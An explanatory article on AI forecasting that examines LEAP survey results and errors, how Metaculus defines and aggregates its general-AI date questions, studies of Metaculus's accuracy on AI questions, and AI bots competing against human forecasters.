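For a third forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in Wave 5 when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The announcement doesn't settle the question, which was about beating superforecasters rather than matching them, but it came well before any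 of the three dates.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are compared with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The models now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to resist the claim, but some superforecasters on LEAP had raised similar objections months earlier. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one of the survey's respondents notes that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Several of those who predicted an early date evidently expected the result to mean little. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI as equal to or better than the best people on standard forecasting questions, but still worse than top superforecasters on conditional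 ones, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

A question's written rules can also make a forecast look wrong when it was nearly right in substance. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

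Judging LEAP by its first results also introduces a bias. If a question asks for the best score by the end of 2026, a score above the forecast can appear at any time, but nobody can know that scores have fallen short until the year ends. The first forecasts to fail will therefore be the ones that were too low. The 2022 tournament's results are better evidence of underestimation, because the institute waited until the questions' dates before comparing the groups.

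### A forecast of votes presented as a probability

The 2025 white paper on LEAP originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of AI progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing it first. One of titotal's examples is easy to adapt. An expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote is:

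expected share = 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Reporting her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by 13 percentage points. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would herself give rapid progress a probability of only about 4%. The published 23% could therefore come from people with very different expectations about AI.

The full question, with its descriptions of the three scenarios, was also three and a half pages long, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. Others probably did too, since the institute's own staff had confused the versions in their report.

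The institute corrected the three passages that used the figure, which now describe the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". A copy of the white paper hosted by ETC Journal still has the old wording, so the "23% chance" may keep circulating. The correction makes the description accurate, but it doesn't fix answers from people who misunderstood the question.

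Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts against them. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. The error affected one question of 18, although that was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. titotal suggests first asking for the expert's own probability, which is what most readers thought they were getting, and then adding questions about the panel that can be scored. This would make the survey longer.

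Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, but Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. If the slowest option assumes a lot of progress, it may lead respondents to expect more than they otherwise would.

The AGI forecast in Wave 8 also depends on what LEAP's panelists will agree about. It is less confusing because respondents did give a probability, but the 80% still combines what they believe about AI with how they expect the panelists to judge it.

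### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were clearly more skeptical of AI than experts were. The gap was smaller in LEAP's early waves, where superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall. By Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on some questions. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier, and they expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

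LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can show that some of them changed their minds. Wave 1 and Wave 8 both included a question on where AI's effect on society by 2040 will rank on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, as would be expected if they had been underestimating AI more than the experts had.

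The gap hasn't closed everywhere. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a separate 2026 survey by Karger and others, in which 38 superforecasters still leaned more toward slow progress than the AI experts did. Which group is more optimistic therefore depends on the question and the year.

### From short-range results to distant dates

The 2022 tournament gives no support for using forecasters' short-range records to decide whom to trust about 2050 or 2100. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter held no consistent view that set them apart from the rest.

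This is a weak test because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and the participants' scores were close together. People who forecast accurately over short ranges may also have good long-range judgment, but there were too few questions to detect such a link. For now, success at predicting benchmark results is little reason to prefer a forecaster's date for AGI.

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly set their forecasts of AI benchmark scores too low, so it is reasonable to expect somewhat higher scores than they predict over the next year or two. It is harder to justify moving the 2050 date earlier for the same reason. LEAP's definition requires success in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the job that takes AI the longest, and no benchmark result shows how long that will be. The definition does, however, exclude physical work, where the laundry forecast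 was too optimistic.

Long-range forecasts also depend on politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI built them mostly by predicting capabilities, often by taking trend lines seriously. Their predictions about politics and culture were much worse, and Nardo thinks these will increasingly shape how AI develops. A war or a strict licensing law could delay AGI by years, even if trend lines look accurate today.

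The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so both groups will have been badly wrong if he does. Otherwise, their Brier scores (the squared difference between forecast and outcome) will be nearly the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081.

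## How Metaculus turns questions into dates for general AI

Metaculus uses lists of tests to decide whether general AI exists, whereas the tournament's question about Nick Bostrom relies on one philosopher's opinion. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus' list of questions showed its users' combined forecasts as 3 September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system". Each is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that a single system has met four conditions. These include exploring part of an old Atari game for weakly general AI and assembling a model Ferrari for general AI.

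### From proposal to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose which proposals to publish and help edit them, and Metaculus staff also launch many questions. Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. Forecasters give a probability on yes-or-no questions, while on date questions they draw a curve showing how likely different dates are, which they can revise until the question closes.

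Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and the administrators follow the written text as closely as they reasonably can. If the facts are unclear, they resolve the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case.

Both outcomes are possible for questions about general AI. A question on the price of ransomware kits was resolved as ambiguous because Microsoft stopped publishing the figure and the administrators found no substitute. Another, on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, didn't define "ignition" clearly enough to be settled. Forecasters who care only about their scores can ignore the chance of either outcome, so the published dates are effectively conditional on the questions resolving normally.

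### How the forecasts are combined

Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest, which is 1, to the newest. It then gives forecast number n this weight:

weight = e^√n

Here e is about 2.718. In this invented example, five people have estimated the chance of general AI by the end of 2030.

| Age of forecast | n | Weight | Share of total weight | Chance by end of 2030 |
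|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 2.72 | 9.3% | 20% |
| 1 year | 2 | 4.11 | 14.1% | 30% |
| 2 months | 3 | 5.65 | 19.3% | 40% |
| 1 week | 4 | 7.39 | 25.3% | 60% |
| 1 day | 5 | 9.36 | 32.0% | 70% |

On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median. Adding up the shares of the weight from the lowest forecast gives 9.3%, 23.4%, 42.7% and 68.0%. The total passes 50% at the fourth person, so the community prediction is that person's forecast, 60%, whereas the ordinary median is 40%.

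On a date question, the same weights combine everyone's curves into one:

0.093 × 20 + 0.141 × 30 + 0.193 × 40 + 0.253 × 60 + 0.320 × 70 = 51%

The combined curve reaches 50% shortly before the end of 2030, so Metaculus would publish that date. With equal weights, the chance by then would be 44%, and the published date would be later.

The formula uses the order of the forecasts and ignores their age. It also favors new forecasts far more strongly on a popular question. If 1,900 people have current forecasts, the newest 60 forecasts hold about half of the total weight and the newest 200 about 91%. The date for general AI therefore depends on far fewer opinions than the "1.9k forecasters" displayed beside the Metaculus question suggests.

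### The tests for weakly general AI

The older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. Its listed author is presumably the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre. Its original title on Metaculus was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, without the word "weakly". A typical college-educated person was supposed to be able to meet all four of the question's conditions easily.

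| Condition | Has a current system passed? | Has anyone run the test? | Is it still possible to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed | Only similar tests | Only an equivalent, because the contest has ended |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande | Probably | Yes | Yes |
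| Reach the 75th percentile on the full math section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, yes; the training limit, unknown | The exam, yes | Yes, but only developers can check the training data |
| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No known pass | No known run by a general-purpose model within these limits | Yes |

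The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress in the game, so four specialized programs joined together would not qualify.

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind that ended after 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with an opponent. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarizes a social media post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 already passed an equivalent test and that only the Atari game remains.

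He may be thinking of a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But those conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus staff pointed out that Loebner judges asked chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests a tougher test than casual conversation. A well-prepared judge could also ask for something AI companies forbid their models to provide and see who refuses.

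A Winograd question tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd challenge and about 78% on WinoGrande, although Mollick credits it with passing this test. Specially trained models have since exceeded 90% on WinoGrande, and today's leading general models probably would too.

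The SAT condition is easy except for the limit on training data. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, well above the 600 that was the 75th percentile in 2016. But practice exams are widely available online, and developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. Some later quotations of the criteria omit the limit. If it still applies, nobody outside the company would know whether a model had passed, even with a perfect score.

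Programs built to explore games, such as Go-Explore, completed the Atari task years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play. Testing a general-purpose model on it would be inexpensive, but a company would gain little from mastering a 1984 video game. People could also dispute whether a model that has already read dozens of walkthroughs is learning the game in the intended sense.

### The tests for the first general AI system

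Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* opened in August 2020 and sets a higher standard. It also requires a unified system, but its conditions need only be achievable by some people, not by a typical graduate.

| Condition | Has a current system passed? | Has anyone run the test? | Is it still possible to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio | No known pass | No known run in this form | Yes |
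| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware | No known pass | No known run | Yes |
| Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average | The average, yes; every subject, doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS, with one attempt at each | Unclear | Rarely with recent models | Yes |

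"Adversarial" means that the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine. This condition and the model car each require only one successful demonstration. The car is probably the hardest part, because robots still do household tasks badly. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would fail, even though its economic effects would be enormous.

Leading models already average more than 90% on MMLU, but the Metaculus condition also requires at least 75% on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. When Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU in 2024, they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some of the errors were in the answer key, so a model that answered every virology question correctly might still score below 75%. Administrators would then have to decide whether to accept a corrected version.

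*When will the first general AI system*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, can resolve in three ways: a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The original rules for weakly general AI were similar but reserved the vote for disputes.

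A developer could therefore settle either question with a credible statement, without publishing any test results. This makes neglected tests less of an obstacle, but a company would still have to care enough to make such a statement, or the author would have to call a vote.

### How one condition can set the date

A question with four conditions resolves only when a system meets all four. If three are already easy and forecasters expect the Atari game to take until 2029, the forecast for the whole question can't be earlier than 2029, however much models improve at mathematics.

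The date can also be late when no single condition looks difficult. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2028. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

The median would then fall after 2028, even though each condition on its own would probably be met by then. But the conditions aren't independent, because better models tend to score higher on several tests at once, so the chance of meeting them all would be between 41% and 80%.

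Someone also has to demonstrate the result or make a credible claim. If there is a 90% chance that a capable system exists by the end of 2028, but only a 50% chance that anyone convinces the administrators that it does, the chance of a resolution dated by then is 45%. A forecaster could therefore expect weakly general AI in 2027 and still give a date after 2028.

### How the dates have moved

The oldest values in this table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the March 2026 value comes from a saved copy on Longterm Wiki. The others come from copies of Metaculus's own pages.

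| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

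In the three months to late October, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about a year earlier, and the date for general AI moved about two years earlier.

The middle half of the probability for general AI lies between March 2028 and October 2036. For weakly general AI, the same range runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The copy was made a month after that range began, so the combined forecast gave at least a 25% chance that weakly general AI had already arrived.

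Old forecasts that nobody has updated could explain some of this. But it could also be a reasonable opinion. A forecaster may suspect that an existing model can already do everything on the list, and the question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the administrators recognize it much later.

For readers who are sure that no existing system qualifies, the median date is later. Removing the 25% leaves 75%, and half of that is 37.5%, so the new median is where the original curve reaches 62.5%. That level is halfway between the curve's figures for September 2027 and November 2029, which puts the date at roughly October 2028. This is an estimate, because Metaculus's curve may not rise evenly between those dates.

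### Why the weakly general date moved later

AI systems improved a lot between August 2025 and July 2026, yet the median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Much of this shift could come from time passing. If forecasters gave the event the same chance in every future month, the median would always be the same distance away, and 11 months without a resolution would move it 11 months later. That leaves five months to explain, plus however much the better systems should have moved the date earlier.

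From November 2025 to July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved later by nine months, while the date for general AI moved earlier by eight months. Growing pessimism about AI overall should have moved both dates later, so the delay is better explained by something particular to the weakly general question, such as the Atari game or the chance that nobody would run a suitable Turing test.

Both dates moved later between August and November 2025, and the general AI date had already moved by more than two years since February. Forecasters may have thought progress was slowing. The group of forecasters may also have changed, since the number of people on the general AI question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 by the end of October.

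Three hundred new forecasters can have a large effect because recent forecasts get more weight. If they had all answered after everyone else, they would have held about 98% of the weight. Their real share was surely smaller, since existing forecasters also update, but the date could have moved by years without anyone changing their mind.

Changes in wording may also have moved the forecast. Replacing "Artificial General Intelligence" with "weakly general AI" in the title should have made people expect an easier test and an earlier date. Stricter readings of the Loebner condition would have the opposite effect. But the main title change came long before 2025, so it can't explain the recent movement.

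Metaculus has a feature for listing "key factors" behind a forecast, but it was little help here. In October 2025, one of the most popular factors on the page for the weakly general AI question was the possibility of an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. The available evidence suggests that both passing time and doubts about the particular tests contributed, but it can't show how much each did.

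### Who forecasts and what they gain

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and forecasters choose which questions to answer. AI Impacts knows how many of the researchers it invited didn't respond, but Metaculus has no list of invited people, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare those who answered with those who didn't. Metaculus says its community is often inspired by altruistic causes, and effective altruism and AI are among its main subjects. People who already expect AI to transform society are probably overrepresented on questions about when it will do so.

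The weighting can make this worse. If 100 enthusiasts updated every week and 1,800 other people rarely returned, the enthusiasts would make up about 5% of the forecasters but hold around 70% of the weight. That doesn't necessarily make the date less accurate, because the enthusiasts might also be the best informed. Metaculus excludes bots from the combined forecast by default.

To reduce the effect of stale predictions, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. This works for a question that lasts a year, but the weakly general AI question opened in 2020 and closes in 2200. A forecast from its first week could remain for 18 years, until 2038.

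Users can also press a button to reaffirm an old forecast. Metaculus' *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* explains that this should improve the combined forecast but doesn't affect the user's own score. A busy forecaster therefore has little personal reason to do it. Old forecasts get little weight, which limits how much they distort the combined forecast on an active question. On a neglected question, though, even the newest forecasts may be years old.

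The rewards for forecasting distant questions are weak. Most forecasters on Metaculus are unpaid, as a commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out. Tournaments offer prize money, but Metaculus divides it when the tournament ends, so they are a poor fit for questions that may take ten years to settle. Metaculus also awards accuracy medals for different time periods, which gives long-range forecasting some recognition. Still, someone who wants a good score this year will do better by studying next month's election than robot assembly.

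Extinction questions have an even worse problem. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Someone who says 90% will get a bad score if humans survive, but won't be alive to get a good one if they don't. The 1% isn't necessarily too low, since people may answer honestly without a reward, but the scoring system can't be what makes it accurate.

### Answering the title instead of the criteria

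Many people who see these forecasts know only the question's title. The Decoder's headline presented the forecast for weakly general AI as a prediction of "human-like AI". The article described the system as able to do everything a typical graduate does easily, but the criteria require only four such tasks.

Critics have argued that the conditions, apart from the Turing test, are narrow tasks, so passing them wouldn't show that a system was good at anything else. The usual reply is that a single system able to do such different things without special training for each would almost have to be general. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because current language models can do several of the tasks and people still disagree about whether to call them generally intelligent.

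Someone opened a market on Manifold called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* because a rigid system that couldn't develop new abilities might meet the question's criteria for general AI. Traders put the chance of a "yes" at 76%, but the market was tiny, and its creator will personally decide the answer.

Some forecasters may also respond only to the question's title, entering a year they already have in mind for AGI without considering the model car or APPS requirements. A comparison with another Metaculus question suggests that the forecasts aren't very consistent. In October 2026, 357 forecasters put the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the forecast date for weakly general AI, 3 September 2027, gives early January 2030, ten months before the date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, the same calculation put superintelligence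 almost three years before general AI.

Most readers would expect general AI to come before superintelligence, so the reverse order is a reason not to take the question titles literally. However, adding medians is only approximate, and a superintelligent program that has never assembled a model car is conceivable.

### What public rules make possible

The best argument for these questions is that people can see exactly what they disagree about. Someone who thinks 2030 is too early for general AI can name the condition that will take longer, and someone who thinks it is too late can argue that general AI need not be able to assemble a model car. Disagreements about AI Impacts' dates are harder to explain because its definition of HLMI covers every task, so respondents may have had quite different obstacles in mind.

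Another advantage is that forecasters can change their answers the same day a company announces a new system, and everyone can see how far the date moves. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, took 21 months to publish. The weakly general question also had 682 comments by October 2026, so readers can look for the arguments behind a change, though they can't tell how many of the forecasters who didn't comment agreed.

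The published date doesn't show which condition each forecaster considers decisive. Metaculus could reveal more by asking for a separate date for each condition and for the announcement that a system has met all four. It already has tools for grouping related questions, and the original text of the weakly general question linked to a separate one on Montezuma's Revenge. If forecasters expected a general-purpose model to finish the game in 2027 but gave 2029 for the whole question, readers would know that something else was causing the delay.

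## How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

Metaculus hasn't settled either of its questions about general AI, but it has settled many smaller AI questions, such as what the best score on a benchmark would be by a given date. Several people have compared the forecasts on these smaller questions with the outcomes. The forecasts were more accurate than guessing but less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects.

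### How the scores work

In the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster's record is the average score over many questions, and lower is better.

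The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the log score, the same 80% forecast scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it doesn't. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
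|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Someone who knows nothing about a question should say 50%, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25, the score usually meant by "chance level". Picking probabilities at random gives a worse average score, 0.33, because some of the random answers are confident and wrong.

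When the answer is a number or a date, the forecast is a curve. The log score then compares the curve's height at the true answer with the height of a flat curve that treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely:

log score = log(height of the forecast curve ÷ height of the flat curve)

A flat forecast scores 0, which is chance level here. Suppose a question allows benchmark scores from 0 to 100 and a forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 60 and 85. Between those scores, the forecaster's curve is four times as high as the flat one, so a result of 70 earns ln(4) = 1.39. If the question had allowed answers up to 200, the same forecast and result would have earned ln(8) = 2.08.

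### Why hard questions spoil comparisons

Even a perfect forecaster gets a bad Brier score on unpredictable events. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p × (1 − p). That is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for events with a 90% chance. A score of 0.20 on AI and 0.12 on elections could mean that the forecasters were less skilled at AI, or only that the AI questions had true chances closer to 50%.

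Chance level can also be too easy to beat. About 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Someone who answered 30% to every question in a typical set, without reading any of them, would score about 0.21.

Small samples are another problem. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecast's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while luck typically shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Each of the three main studies of Metaculus's record on AI had fewer than half that many.

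### Three studies of the record

Charles Dillon, a forecaster volunteering for the research group Rethink Priorities, did the earliest of these studies in 2021. Metaculus and Open Philanthropy published theirs in 2023.

| | Dillon | Metaculus | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved AI questions | 64 (41 yes-or-no, 16 numeric, 7 dates) | 152 (64 yes-or-no, 88 numeric or date) | 69 from one tournament, with numeric answers |
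| Forecast scored | Mainly the community prediction | Community prediction and Metaculus Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
| When | A quarter of the way through each question's life | Averaged over each question's life | When the question closed |
| Main score | Brier 0.203 | Brier 0.207 for the community | Mean log score 0.701 |

Dillon chose an early point to exclude the last days of a question, when the answer is often obvious. But few people had answered by that early point. The median question on a separate AI section of the site had only 12 predictions, compared with 39 for the AI questions on the main site.

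The community's Brier score of 0.203 was only slightly better than chance. Of the 41 yes-or-no developments, 11 (27%) happened. Forecasting 27% every time would have scored slightly better, at about 0.196, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. The numeric forecasts were badly overconfident. Only 2 of the 16 results fell within the middle half of the forecast curve, compared with the 8 or so expected. If the questions were independent and the curves accurate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

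Two years later, another analysis put the community's Brier score on AI at 0.237 and called this close to random. In its own study, Metaculus (2023) argued that this figure came from a small subset of the site's AI questions, and that the score for all 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207. When its staff ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, luck alone produced a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration on hard questions, but doesn't prove it.

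For the 88 questions with numeric or date answers, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and averages the results. The community scored 0.096, and a flat forecast would have scored 0.172. The community's score was 44% better than chance, compared with 17% for the yes-or-no questions.

The staff had an interest in a good result and hadn't published their code, though outsiders could download the forecasts. An independent check with a tougher baseline supports their main finding. The baseline forecast each AI question from how earlier questions in the same categories had resolved. It scored 0.248, no better than answering 50% every time, while the community scored 0.210 on a slightly larger set of questions.

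Open Philanthropy (2023) paid for the questions in the AI Progress Tournament, which offered prize money and covered benchmarks, computing power, numbers of papers and economic measures. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The mean log score at closing was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which means they beat a flat curve. If the scores use the natural logarithm, which the analysis doesn't specify, 0.701 means that the forecast curve was typically about twice as high as a flat one at the true answer, and 2.17 means almost nine times as high.

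The 70% sounds worse than it is. A Metaculus researcher pointed out in a comment that a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat curve only two times in three. The perfect forecast gives totals such as 2 and 12 a lower probability than the flat curve does, so it scores worse when one of them comes up.

The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 may also overstate the difference in skill. As the benchmark example showed, doubling the range of allowed answers raises the score by 0.69 without any change in the forecast. If AI questions have narrower ranges than other questions, that would explain part of the gap.

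### Why the studies disagree

Metaculus reports that its forecasts on numeric questions "robustly outperform" simple baselines, while Open Philanthropy says they narrowly beat chance. The two studies probably share many questions, because Metaculus included a series called "Forecasting AI Progress". Much of the disagreement comes from scoring the forecasts differently.

Suppose the answer to a question is 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a forecaster put 99% of the probability very close to 75 and spread the other 1% evenly across the scale. The CRPS is about 0.05, far better than the 0.17 for a flat forecast, because 75 is close to 80. The log score is ln(0.01) = −4.6, far worse than the flat forecast's zero, because the forecaster had almost ruled out 80. Metaculus staff confirmed that the community was overconfident on its worst AI questions of this type. Forecasts that are close but too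 narrow would look good in Metaculus's study and poor in Open Philanthropy's.

Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, whereas most Metaculus questions stay open until shortly before. Comparing the two groups at closing therefore compares long-range AI forecasts with last-minute forecasts on other subjects. The same researcher called this a bit unfair and suggested averaging over the whole time each question was open. Results also vary a lot between sets of AI questions. An earlier AI tournament on the site had a mean of 1.766 on 11 numeric questions.

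The studies also differed in which forecast they scored. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from the middle to correct for excessive caution. On yes-or-no AI questions it scored 0.182, clearly better than the community prediction's 0.207. But Metaculus retired it in November 2024, so its record doesn't apply directly to the community predictions shown today.

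Correlated questions are a weakness in all three studies, as they were in the 2022 tournament. If each pair of results had a correlation of 0.1, the average over 64 questions would be about as reliable as one over nine independent questions. Metaculus calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck explained its score on numeric questions, but this calculation treats the questions as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

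### Too fast or too slow

The forecasts haven't consistently overestimated or underestimated AI progress. In Dillon's study, the median probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 yes-or-no developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would be 2.5% under the median probabilities, but 25% under the lower probabilities of the 25th-percentile forecaster. On the numeric questions, progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight.

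Dillon's date questions are harder to interpret. Six of the seven that had resolved did so early, but this would be expected if most of the 41 date questions concerned events years away. Dillon therefore also looked at the 11 questions that forecasts had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. The forecasts implied at least five or six resolutions, and there were four. Up to 40 AI questions were also overdue for a decision, and the person who had promised to settle them still hadn't done so 18 months later.

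Some developments failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. In one case, nobody seemed to have tried the task. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but its developers hadn't submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. The outcomes of the questions about general AI can also depend on factors other than what AI can do.

Open Philanthropy found that forecasts across the whole tournament were not consistently too high or too low, but the errors differed clearly by type of question. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers. Their forecasts for economic measures were slightly too high, though that could be chance. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament.

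Open Philanthropy's analyst raised the possibility that AI improves faster than expected in tests but changes the world more slowly than expected, then gave reasons to doubt it. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

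### AI systems in Metaculus tournaments

The newer evidence mostly covers AI as a forecaster, on questions about every subject. Metaculus has run tournaments since 2024 in which AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions as a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The Pros' answers are hidden from the bots. The comparison uses a version of the log score:

head-to-head score = 100 × (ln(bots' probability) − ln(Pros' probability))

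Both probabilities are the ones given to what happened, so a negative average means the Pros did better. The 2024 and 2025 results come from *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own experiments, and the spring 2026 results come from Metaculus's report on that tournament.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
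| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.3 means about 1% less. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments but nearly caught up by the fifth, which compared the two teams on 99 questions.

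The Pros still did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, which brought the averages close together. A team can win most questions and still be less accurate overall if it is slightly too confident and occasionally loses by a lot. Individually, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, so the bots did better as a team than separately.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its community by April and the Pros by mid-2027. By May, its review described them as close to the community's accuracy, so the April date was probably a little early. The projection covered ordinary models with a standard set of instructions, not the specialized bots that nearly matched the Pros.

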